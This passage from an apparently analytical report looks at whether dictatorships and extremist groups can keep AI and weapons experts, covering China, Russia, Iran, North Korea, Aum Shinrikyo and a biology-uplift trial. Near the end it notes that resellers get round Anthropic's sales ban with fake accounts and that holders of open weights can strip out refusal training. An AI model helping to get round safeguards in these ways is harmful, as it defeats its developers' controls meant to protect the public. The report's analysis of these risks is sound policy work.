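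The officials seem to fear mainly that people who leave will take technology with them. They were alarmed, for example, when the American company Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that had moved to Singapore. The Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase and, the Financial Times reported, barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China while it investigated.

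Nobody has yet measured how these limits affect recruitment. The latest NeurIPS figures come from December 2025, before the approval rules, so China's success in keeping researchers does not depend on those rules. The limits could even leave China with fewer researchers. The Straits Times suggests that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough for the government to notice. Chinese researchers in California also have a new reason not to return, since their children could then need permission to take a holiday. Both effects would take a few years to show up in the data.

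Exit restrictions may keep China's current AI experts in the country, as they kept Soviet experts under Stalin, but a 22-year-old Chinese programmer can still apply to a foreign university.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese companies are close behind the leading American ones, though estimates of the gap differ. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

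Artificial Analysis, a company that combines the results of many tests into a single index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026. The Chinese company Xiaomi says that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, the highest of any open-weight model. The gap of about 12 points cannot be converted directly into a lead in months, and Chinese companies may have stronger models whose weights they have not published. But China has clearly stayed near the frontier without reaching it.

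The most obvious handicap is compute. In October 2022, the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, then sold slower versions in China. The government restricted those in 2023 and has changed the rules several times since. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip that was no longer its best.

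Chinese developers say that limited access to chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at less than 20%. He said that OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to research, whereas serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. Both men had reason to blame something other than their own staff, but their complaint fits the outside evidence. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of the large AI computing clusters it could identify found that about 75% of their combined computing power was in the United States and 15% in China.

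Chinese chipmakers are replacing some of the missing chips and now supply 41% of the AI chips sold in China, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited by The Decoder. Training models on these chips has been harder than running finished ones. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's.

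Chips probably explain more of the gap than a shortage of good researchers does, though the two are hard to separate and nobody has worked out how much each contributes. The median number of citations to DeepSeek's researchers rose from 249 to 681 in about a year, which the Hoover Institution attributes partly to how quickly the field took up the company's 2025 work. If Chinese researchers were much weaker, we would expect foreign researchers to ignore their methods.

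Past emigration may still explain some of China's lag in AI. About 35% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2025 had earned their first degree in China, roughly as many as had earned theirs in the United States. If they had all stayed in China, Chinese AI research would presumably be stronger and American research weaker. Some Chinese companies may be close behind partly because they train their models on the outputs of American ones, so the gap between the two countries' research teams may be larger than the gap between their models.

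### AI-tocracy

China's government buys surveillance tools from AI companies to prevent protests, a source of demand that companies in democracies mostly lack. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether this demand helps both the government and the companies by studying facial recognition, which lets police identify people in camera footage.

They combined three kinds of data. They identified 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from news reports. A Ministry of Finance database of almost three million government contracts showed which local police forces had bought facial recognition and when. Software registrations and news of export deals showed what 7,837 facial-recognition companies had produced and sold abroad.

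They first found that police buy more facial recognition technology after unrest. When a district had one standard deviation more unrest than usual in a quarter, its purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Unrest might not be the cause if, say, fast-growing cities have both more protests and more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only unrest that they could predict from the weather. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, but it should not otherwise affect whether police buy software. This method gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

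Weather that normally brought people onto the streets produced less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Police forces that bought more facial recognition also hired fewer officers afterwards, which supports the worry that AI could make a ruler less dependent on people who might refuse orders.

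Finally, they compared companies before and after they won their first police contract in a district with a lot of recent unrest. Within two years these companies were producing about ten more software products each, an increase of 48.6%. Many of the new products were for commercial customers. The companies also gained more from these contracts than others did from selling to hospitals or banks in the same districts. One likely reason is that police contracts give a company access to huge amounts of data. One contract, for example, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

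The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, though from a low base, since the whole dataset contains only 176 export deals. Companies that won no contracts did not seem to suffer.

This is good evidence that repression can support innovation, which the retention argument leaves out, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI. Newly registered software may be only a small improvement on an older product, and Beraja and colleagues describe most of these products as minor inventions. The data also end before large language models became important. Images of 30 million faces can help a company build a better face-recognition system, but they do little to help a model write code.

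### Creativity against data

In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) offer a framework for how repression might affect AI research. They argue that an authoritarian government loses creative research but gains data, and that the country's success in AI depends on which matters more.

Censorship can make foreign research slower and more expensive to reach, so researchers read less of it even when they can get it. In 2013, Peking University reportedly charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the domestic internet but $14.50 for the whole internet.

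Surveillance may also make people less creative. Karpa and colleagues borrow the psychologist Teresa Amabile's image of a maze with many exits. Someone who expects a reward or fears an evaluation will rush to the nearest exit, while someone who enjoys the maze may explore it and find a better one. In a 1993 experiment they cite, people became less motivated when they thought someone was watching to check up on them, but more motivated when they thought the watcher wanted to help. Applied to science, this suggests that a closely monitored laboratory would produce many competent papers but few new ideas.

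Chinese companies benefit from weaker privacy rules and can sometimes use data the state has collected. Karpa and colleagues concluded that China might overtake the United States if AI came to depend mainly on larger datasets, but that the United States would probably keep its lead if progress required another breakthrough like deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. They said that nobody had tested this hypothesis.

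Publication data from 2015 to 2019 seemed to support the idea that China produced quantity without quality. Of the 20 institutions with the most AI publications, 13 were Chinese, but only one Chinese institution was among the top 20 for papers in leading science journals. That contrast looks much weaker now. In 2025, for the first time, more NeurIPS papers had lead authors based in China than in either America or Europe. The biggest ideas may still come from elsewhere, since a conference paper need not contain a breakthrough.

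The framework also left out computing power, which turned out to be China's main problem. Karpa and colleagues quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee's view that data becomes decisive once a country has enough computing power and engineers. But developers of large language models keep needing more computing power, and most of the models' training data comes from public text and code rather than surveillance cameras. China's advantage in surveillance data is therefore less useful than it looked in 2021, and its losses in creativity have been smaller than the framework suggested.

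### Russia

Many programmers and scientists left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and more followed when the government began to conscript reservists that September. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists had gone abroad, roughly 10% of the workforce of Russian IT companies, but that most of them still worked for Russian companies.

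The government tried to keep the rest with privileges, as Stalin had done with physicists. It offered IT workers cheap mortgages and exempted many from military service. But Yandex, the country's leading internet company, broke up anyway. Its Dutch parent sold the Russian business in 2024 and kept a smaller international one, with more than a thousand staff outside Russia. That business, now called Nebius, rents AI computing power to Western companies.

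At the same time, the security services arrested three leading researchers on high-speed flight for treason in 2022 and 2023, all from a single institute in Novosibirsk. President Putin especially prized their field and has often boasted about Russia's hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. After secret trials, a court sentenced Anatoly Maslov to 14 years in prison and the institute's director, Alexander Shiplyuk, to 15. Reuters reported that investigators suspected Shiplyuk of giving away secrets at a conference in China, and that he said the information was freely available online.

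In a 2023 open letter, colleagues of the three men wrote that scientists could now face treason charges for giving a talk or publishing an article, even when the institute had first checked it for secrets, and that the best young people were leaving science. A purge can thus discourage people it did not target. But Russia has kept building and firing hypersonic missiles, so any damage may appear only in later designs.

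Russia trains its own AI models. Sber, the country's largest bank, makes GigaChat and in November 2025 published a version with about 700 billion weights. Yandex also has its own models, though it started one from the weights of a Chinese model. None of these models has ranked near the top of the main international comparisons. The Economist's sample of NeurIPS authors included only ten who worked in Russia, compared with 2,152 in China.

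Emigration only partly explains why Russia is behind in AI. Nvidia stopped selling chips to Russia in 2022, and the country already had few. In November 2021 its fastest publicly known supercomputer, which belonged to Yandex, had about 1,600 Nvidia chips. Large American AI data centres now have hundreds of thousands. Russia would probably be far from the frontier even if all its programmers had stayed, so it is a poor test of whether losing researchers holds a country back in AI.

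### Iran

Iran has good universities but has been losing many of their graduates for decades. Stanford University's Iran 2040 Project estimated in 2020 that 3.1 million people born in Iran lived abroad, up from about half a million before the 1979 revolution, and that about 110,000 of the emigrants were active researchers. Some left because of repression and others because sanctions and inflation had ruined their prospects at home. Iran mostly let them go, as Yugoslavia did.

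The same NeurIPS sample included six authors working in Iran and 76 in Israel, which has about a ninth of Iran's population. Visa rules and sanctions make it hard for Iranians to take part in international conferences, so the sample probably overstates the difference. Iranian developers have released language models in Persian, but at least some are adapted from foreign open-weight models.

Israel is widely believed to have assassinated several Iranian nuclear scientists from 2010 onwards. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that Israeli air strikes in June 2025 killed at least 14 more, and that their deaths would set Iran back by a number of years. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, doubted that strikes could destroy knowledge Iran had built up over decades. If Zarka is right, the delay is evidence that experts are hard to replace, but not that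 repression drives them away, because these scientists had stayed and were working for the government.

A government that expected its AI researchers to become targets might hide them or keep them under guard. This would protect them from attack but cut them off from colleagues abroad.

### North Korea

North Korea has very little brain drain because it lets almost no one leave. It also finds and trains mathematical talent well. Its team came fourth at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2019, and students from a university in Pyongyang came eighth at that year's world programming finals.

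North Korean scientists also publish research on AI. Hyuk Kim, a researcher on nuclear proliferation, reviewed some of it for the website 38 North in January 2024. He found studies on detecting face masks, nuclear reactor safety and war games, some written with foreign colleagues, including Chinese ones. These are small projects that use well-known methods. In 2016 the UN Security Council ordered countries to suspend most scientific cooperation with North Korea, but it did not stop completely.

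North Korea also sends computer specialists abroad, mostly to China and Russia. American officials say that thousands of them work for foreign companies under false identities, and that the government takes most of their pay. Supervisors watch them, and their families at home can suffer if they defect. These controls are brutal, but few of the workers defect, and some gain years of experience with modern software. Supervision abroad can fail, as it did in 2016, when an 18-year-old North Korean competitor at the Mathematical Olympiad in Hong Kong slipped away from his team and took refuge in the South Korean consulate.

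The government has used these skills mainly to get money. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion, or about 5% of the country's annual output, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. So North Korea has kept enough experts to run some of the world's most successful hacking teams. Frontier AI is out of its reach mainly because the country lacks chips, electricity and money, though it also has few people who have trained a large model.

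### Losses in democracies

Democracies lose AI researchers too, and India is the clearest example. Its graduates made up 11% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2019, as many as Europe's, but only 28 authors in the 2025 sample worked in India. India keeps far fewer of its top AI researchers than China, a one-party state, does. It offers them less money and fewer leading laboratories, and these seem to matter more than the form of government.

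Researchers' own answers are consistent with this. In *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 authors from two leading AI conferences in 2019. Professional opportunities affected decisions about moving for 91% of them. Most also cited the political climate, though people living in Asia were less likely to. Of those living outside the United States, 58% said there was at least a one-in-four chance that they would move there within three years. China was not among the five most popular destinations overall, but 53% of those with first degrees from China would consider moving there.

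The United States has made it harder for researchers to enter the country and less pleasant for them to stay. In the same survey, 69% of the researchers living in the United States said visa problems seriously hindered good AI research there. From 2018, the American government also prosecuted a number of Chinese-born scientists over suspected links with China, and many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt the government had racially profiled them.

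American policy became harsher in 2025. In May the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, although Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers. His administration also cancelled more than a thousand grants from the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked about its researchers' links to China.

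Fewer people appear to be coming to the United States. The Institute of International Education found that American universities enrolled 17% fewer new international students in autumn 2025 than a year earlier. The evidence that people are leaving is less clear. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, cites a March 2025 survey by the journal Nature in which about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States said they were considering leaving. That survey covered every kind of scientist, the people most worried about the government were probably the most likely to answer, and those considering leaving may not do so. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports a growing number of departures. It quotes a warning from Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research organisation, that returnees take tacit knowledge with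 them.

These losses help China directly. Some of its recent success in keeping graduates comes from America's unfriendliness rather than Beijing's own actions, so a more welcoming American government could probably reverse part of that success.

### Authoritarian rule and active purges

The share of China's top AI graduates who worked in China doubled between 2019 and 2025, even as Xi Jinping tightened political control. Chinese salaries and laboratories also improved in those years, and American visas became harder to get. Repression may still have driven some researchers away, but the increase shows that other factors can outweigh its effect.

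An active purge is different because it threatens the researchers themselves. A Chinese engineer who avoids politics can reasonably expect to keep his job and his freedom, even if he needs permission to travel. In 1933 a Jewish professor in Göttingen could do nothing to make himself acceptable to the Nazis, and today a specialist in hypersonic flight in Novosibirsk may be imprisoned for giving a lecture that was approved. People have much stronger reasons to leave, or to stop doing important research, when good behaviour does not protect them.

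Democracies can create a milder form of the same problem by treating a whole group as suspects. The United States treated Qian Xuesen this way in 1950, and Chinese researchers who say their phones were searched at American airports face some of the same suspicion. They are in far less danger than the scientists in Novosibirsk, and most of them have stayed in the United States.

China has so far punished a few AI entrepreneurs without turning on AI researchers as a group. Beraja and colleagues say the authorities detained Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, for months after he angered the Communist Party. Alibaba's engineers kept working, and many American start-ups now build products on the company's Qwen models. The retention argument would apply much more strongly to China if the party began to treat those engineers as it treated Ma.

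## Whether extremist groups can recruit and keep experts

An extremist group usually has no universities to train experts and no border it can close to keep them in, so it has to attract people who could work elsewhere. The biographies of violent Islamists cast doubt on the common assumption that scientists and engineers would stay away because they are trained to test claims and can earn a good living.

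### Engineers among violent Islamists

*Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2009) found that engineers were three to four times as common among violent Islamists as the share of engineering students in Islamic countries would predict. *Engineers of Jihad* (Carnegie Endowment, 2009), a summary of a talk by Hertog, reported that members of radical Islamist groups were four times as likely as the general population to have had higher education. About 44% of the violent members whose field of study was known had studied engineering.

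The pattern also holds outside the Muslim world. Hot Air's *Does engineering education breed terrorists?* (2016), which reprints part of a press article, reports that 27 of 40 jihadists who had studied abroad were engineers, as were 32 of 71 extremists who were born or grew up in Western countries. By comparison, 16.2% of all university students choose engineering, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers. Maclean's reports a much larger disparity in *Why do so many jihadis have engineering degrees?*, with engineers 14 times as common among known Islamist extremists as chance would explain. That figure presumably compares them with the whole population, most of whom never went to university.

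Gambetta and Hertog offer two explanations. The first is relative deprivation, the feeling of having less than one was led to expect. Engineering attracted ambitious students in the Middle East, and many then failed to find work that matched their degrees. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers found good jobs more easily, few became violent. This frustration explains less about extremists who grew up in the West, so they add a second explanation, a mindset that includes a preference for order and a dislike of ambiguity. They think it draws some people both to engineering and to movements that offer an answer to every question. In their 2016 book, *Engineers of jihad*, they point out that engineers are absent from left-wing extremist groups, where graduates in the humanities and social sciences are prominent.

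Critics have objected more to the explanations than to the count. Reading Religion's *Engineers of Jihad* criticizes the book for avoiding the relationship between jihad and Islam, a strange omission in a study of why people join jihadist groups. The mindset is also hard to check, since nobody gave these militants personality tests before they joined. The evidence about right-wing extremists has changed too. Gambetta and Hertog's earlier paper, also called *Engineers of Jihad*, found that engineers were present but not over-represented among them, while their later work found that they were over-represented.

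The count shows that technical people do join violent movements, but these movements may still be unable to staff a laboratory. Engineers can make up 44% of a group even if only a tiny share of all engineers join it, and someone trained to build bridges can't necessarily do research. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers adds that the study found no evidence that technical skills explain why so many jihadists are engineers. If they don't explain it, these groups mostly take the engineers who come to them rather than picking the ones they need.

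### Aum Shinrikyo's scientists

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and more than 6,000 needed hospital treatment. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, later interviewed members in prison, including some on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) and its revised Japanese edition, *オウム真理教* (2012), give the fullest account of the movement's weapons programmes. The evidence has gaps because the prison limited each interview to an hour and allowed no recordings, and the head of the biological programme refused to be interviewed.

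Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga school in 1984. It had about 1,300 members in mid-1987 and 4,000 by the end of 1989. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Many recruits came from universities, where Asahara lectured.

Six senior members formed the core of Aum's scientific leadership. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics at Osaka University and done research at Kobe Steel. Seiichi Endo had been a graduate student at Kyoto University's virus research centre. Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Fumihiro Joyu, who had studied telecommunications, left Japan's space agency after a month to become a monk. Kiyohide Hayakawa had trained in landscape engineering and worked for a construction company.

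All six first came to Aum between 1986 and 1989, before it had a weapons programme, and most of them were looking for spiritual experience. Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed Tsuchiya, write that he went to a meditation session with a friend in 1989 and felt himself leave his body. When his parents found out in 1991 that he had stopped going to university, they locked him in at home, and he escaped to Aum. A 1995 US Senate staff report, published by FAS, says he reportedly joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university. The account from Danzig and colleagues seems more reliable on why he joined, though a good laboratory may have given him a reason to stay.

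Murai and Joyu gave up jobs that most graduates would have envied. High pay therefore does not always prevent recruitment, because the people most likely to join such a movement may be bored by their careers. But Aum had to work with whatever specialities its converts happened to have, whereas a government that wants a microbiologist can advertise for one.

### Money and lax policing

Aum was rich for a group of its size. Its monks and nuns gave it everything they owned. In 1990 it spent about $7 million on a parliamentary election in which Asahara won only 1,783 of some 500,000 votes in his constituency. Bleek writes that Aum still had millions of dollars for its weapons programmes. It controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

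The police also left Aum alone for a long time. In August 1989, after Aum had harassed Tokyo government officials and threatened to sue, the government registered it as a religious corporation, which gave it tax advantages and legal protection from state interference. That November, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, his wife and their one-year-old son. Sakamoto was a lawyer for families who wanted their children back from the movement. Relatives found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' flat. Police did not come to question Aum until 16 days after the murders, by which time Asahara and several of the killers were in Germany.

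Japan had no law that specifically banned making poison gas, so the police could not prosecute Aum for it even when they had evidence. Wittes (2011) quotes the columnist David Ignatius making this point in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*.

### How Aum kept people

Aum's monks and nuns had to cut off their families and friends. This worked well to keep them in the group as long as they stayed inside its compounds. During the 1990 election campaign, many of them went out to canvass voters, saw ordinary life again and returned to it. One of Sakamoto's killers, Kazuaki Okazaki, fled with about $1.5 million and bargained with Asahara to keep part of it in return for his silence.

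Others who wanted to leave fared worse. Shuji Taguchi had watched a friend drown during a training exercise and knew that the leaders had hidden the death. When he decided to leave in early 1989, Asahara had him tied up in a container and sent five senior members to ask whether he still meant to go. They strangled him when he did not change his mind.

Crimes like this bound the leaders together, because anyone who left could face a murder charge. Toshihiro Ouchi, one of the men in the container, later testified that Asahara always assigned crimes to several people at once, so that they watched each other and each assumed somebody else would object if something was wrong.

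Aum also had a way of dealing with members' doubts. Nakagawa became depressed after helping to kill the Sakamoto family. Murai told Asahara, who had Nakagawa confined for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, with recordings of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa told the interviewers that he came out mentally stable and with more trust in Asahara. He worked on the weapons programmes for years afterwards.

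Aum kept its scientists through coercion and shared guilt, which worked on a dozen people who lived together under their leader's watch. These methods would be hard to apply to hundreds of researchers, most of whom would have to learn about the crimes before shared guilt could keep them in the group.

### Failure with biology, partial success with chemistry

Aum made several attempts to spread disease or biological poisons between 1990 and 1993, and apparently harmed no one. For one attempt, the group produced hundreds of tonnes of material. A member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not become ill.

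Endo, who ran this work, had studied viruses, but both agents Aum seriously pursued came from bacteria. He put a physicist, Kenichi Hirose, in charge of producing one of them. Danzig said when the report came out that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought chemical weapons were different, because a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

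Aum's Tsuchiya was a trained chemist, much better qualified for his task than Endo or Hirose were for theirs, and the chemical programme killed people. Before the subway attack, members had used sarin against judges hearing a case involving the movement. Fox News reports that the judges survived but eight people in a nearby apartment building died.

Even so, the revised edition of the study concludes that the plant Aum built to mass-produce sarin never made any, although its chemists made considerable amounts on a laboratory scale. Nakagawa believed that the plant would have succeeded within a few more years. That is one participant's guess, but the police did end the programme while its scientists still had ideas to try.

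### Secrecy, loyalty and the leader's wishes

Aum's leaders did most of the important weapons work themselves. This kept it secret, but Danzig and colleagues conclude that it also greatly limited the skills available to the programmes. There may well have been better microbiologists among the ordinary members or at the universities where Aum recruited, but asking them for help would have meant telling more people about the work. For similar reasons, and because Asahara preferred to be self-sufficient, members often made things they could have bought.

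Asahara promoted people for their devotion. He awarded spiritual titles to those who endured the harshest training, and those with high titles ran Aum's "ministries". Murai, an astrophysicist, became head of science and technology in this way. The hierarchy let Aum start and fund projects quickly, but it put those projects under people who, Danzig and colleagues judged, were not well placed to direct them.

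Asahara's enthusiasms also used up time. Bleek describes members looking into plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and visiting an archive in Serbia to study the inventor Nikola Tesla's ideas about causing earthquakes. The movement bought land in Australia to look for uranium. It restarted its biological programme in 1992, apparently on a whim of Asahara's. After the programme failed again, he decided the United States had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

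Aum's fear of the police harmed its weapons programs more than police action did. When officers arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in autumn 1990, they did not know that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. Aum assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled both its chemical and its biological facilities, which set its work back by more than a year.

Bleek thinks that Aum's incompetence contributed to its failures about as much as the difficulty of the task did, and that another group might do better. Aum's persistence is also a reason not to be reassured by those failures. Secrecy, loyalty tests and an erratic leader made its science slow and bad, but its scientists kept working through accidents, wasted money and years of useless results, and the group went on to kill people.

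### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Al-Qaeda did no better than Aum, even though the Taliban government protected it in Afghanistan until late 2001, while Aum had to hide from the government of a rich country. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command and a surgeon, recruited a Pakistani government microbiologist, Rauf Ahmad, to start a biological programme in 1999. Al-Qaeda later turned to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from California, who worked at a laboratory in Kandahar for some months in 2001. The American-led invasion ended the work, and the programme is not known to have produced a usable weapon.

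In *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*, Daly, Parachini and Rosenau examine both groups' efforts to get nuclear weapons. They conclude that money and a state's protection do not guarantee success, and that swindlers have fooled even sophisticated terrorists looking for nuclear material. A group without its own experts is easy to cheat because it can't tell what it is buying.

Islamic State came closest to having a state's resources. When it captured Mosul in 2014, it gained a large city with a university, laboratories and government scientists who had not fled. It asked Suleiman al-Afari, a geologist at Iraq's industry ministry, to help supervise the production of a chemical weapon. After his capture, he said that the group had become the government and he now worked for it. Islamic State used chemical weapons, but they were crude and killed far fewer people than its guns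 and bombs. It had put a scientist to work outside his field, and coalition air strikes killed some of its specialists.

A group that holds territory can therefore staff a programme by drafting residents instead of persuading people to join. But the territory also gives its enemies a target to bomb. Both groups lost their safe territory within a few years, which left little time to train scientists.

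### Tacit knowledge and what AI might add to it

Danzig's remark about a feel for bacteria concerns tacit knowledge, which is the subject of *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University. She compared the Soviet and American biological programmes with smaller ones, including Aum's, and argued that materials and written instructions are not enough for a programme to succeed. People who write instructions leave out what they do without thinking, and a newcomer notices the omission only when an experiment fails.

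Some of this knowledge is also spread across a team. One person may know how to make a step work at the bench and another how to make it work at a larger scale, so they must work together for years and talk freely. Managers of a secret programme discourage this by separating people to stop leaks. On this view, how a group is organised matters as much as its members' degrees.

Aum's biological programme fits the theory well but is only weak evidence for it, because many things went wrong and, as Bleek points out, any one of them might have been enough to stop the programme.

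The usual reply is that AI can now provide some of the help a mentor would. Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and assess a photograph of a failed experiment. If that were enough to turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, groups like Aum would need fewer experts.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The participants were 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts, where they worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters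 switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days earlier. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no effect and a fairly large one.

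The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result on the main measure is therefore much stronger evidence against a large benefit from those models than against a moderate one.

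The participants' experience partly supports Ouagrham-Gormley. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show how a skilled person does the work. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

But two details fit poorly with the tacit knowledge argument. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half the people without AI managed it. Many more participants failed at a task that involved choosing the right pieces of DNA and reagents. The models often gave wrong answers on that task, which is a problem with explicit knowledge, the kind that AI developers find easiest to improve.

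The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence about what a beginner could do with a chatbot in mid-2025, but rather weak evidence about what a trained chemist could do with one now. AI models have become much more capable since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and they mention newer biology models that make fewer mistakes of this kind. The participants also did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or hide from the police, all of which Aum found difficult.

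This evidence is even weaker when applied to building AI. Laboratory work has to be learned through physical practice, while an AI engineer's skill lies mostly in code, measurements and judgement about what to try next. An AI model can read and write code directly, so it may replace more of an engineer's tacit knowledge than of a biologist's.

### Could such a group train a frontier model?

About a dozen people in Aum's inner circle carried out its crimes and ran its secret programmes. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. Even if only a tenth of them were essential to its models, an extremist group would have to find hundreds of people with rare skills who shared its beliefs. There is no public sign that any such group has attracted people who have trained a frontier model.

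Nearly all extremist groups lack the money to develop a leading model. Aum's election campaign cost about $7 million, while the final training run of a leading model now costs hundreds of millions. Islamic State at its height could have paid for a final run if it had stopped funding its war, but not for the far more expensive experiments that come first.

Secrecy would also be harder. Aum bought land through a front company and hid its factories in religious compounds. A group training a frontier model would have to buy chips and electricity without attracting attention. If it rented the chips instead, it wouldn't need to hide a data center, but the cloud company would learn a good deal about it. Aum dismantled its plants because of the 1990 arrests, even though they had nothing to do with weapons, and a long training run would give the police much more time to notice something.

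The retention argument's conclusion, that the actor will fail to build frontier AI, is therefore most likely to hold for small extremist groups. But they would fail even if they kept every expert they recruited, because they lack the money and the compute. Their failure is little evidence of whether a wealthy dictatorship would fail for lack of scientists.

### A faction inside a laboratory or a state

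An extremist faction inside an AI company or a government would already have chips, money and skilled colleagues. Aum gave up this kind of access by telling recruits to renounce the world, so Murai left Kobe Steel and Joyu left the space agency. A movement that told its converts to keep their jobs would have kept their access too. Bleek reports that Aum got some of its biological material from a sympathiser outside the movement after failing to steal it.

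*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that the danger of an AI-assisted coup may be particularly acute in the United States, because a few companies there have the most advanced systems and some of their leaders have shown erratic judgement or questionable character. This concern is about concentrated control and applies even if none of these leaders is a fanatic.

A hidden faction would still depend on colleagues who did not share its aims, and it would have to deceive them or win them over. If it took control openly, many of the staff might leave, which is the same problem a new dictatorship would face. But a faction that already had a finished model could do without people it would have needed to train one.

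Employers would find it hard to screen such people out. Gambetta and Hertog's findings don't help, because many harmless people also like order and have engineering degrees. Murai's fellow students remembered him as a quiet man with good marks.

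## Obtaining advanced AI without building it

Islamic State could never have trained a frontier model, but any of its supporters with a laptop can use one. A regime or group that can't keep enough scientists to build advanced AI can obtain it in several other ways. The skilled people needed range from almost none for a subscription to a full research staff for a hired laboratory.

### Buying access

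A paying customer sends requests over the internet to a model that runs on the developer's computers. Anyone who can describe a task clearly can get useful work from it. Connecting it to a ministry's files takes a few programmers, but they don't need to know how to train a model.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Resellers get around this ban with fake accounts, and Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 of them at once. The ban makes access more expensive and less reliable but doesn't prevent it.

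A bigger problem for a secretive buyer is that the seller can see the requests and close the account. A seller can also keep its strongest model for a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. A government that wants to keep its use secret would therefore prefer to run a model on its own machines.

### Downloading an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. Users can run it privately, and the developer can't take it back. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can remove this training.

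Several estimates from 2026 compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests. Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged that it was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

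| Source and date | Ability compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | about 6 months |
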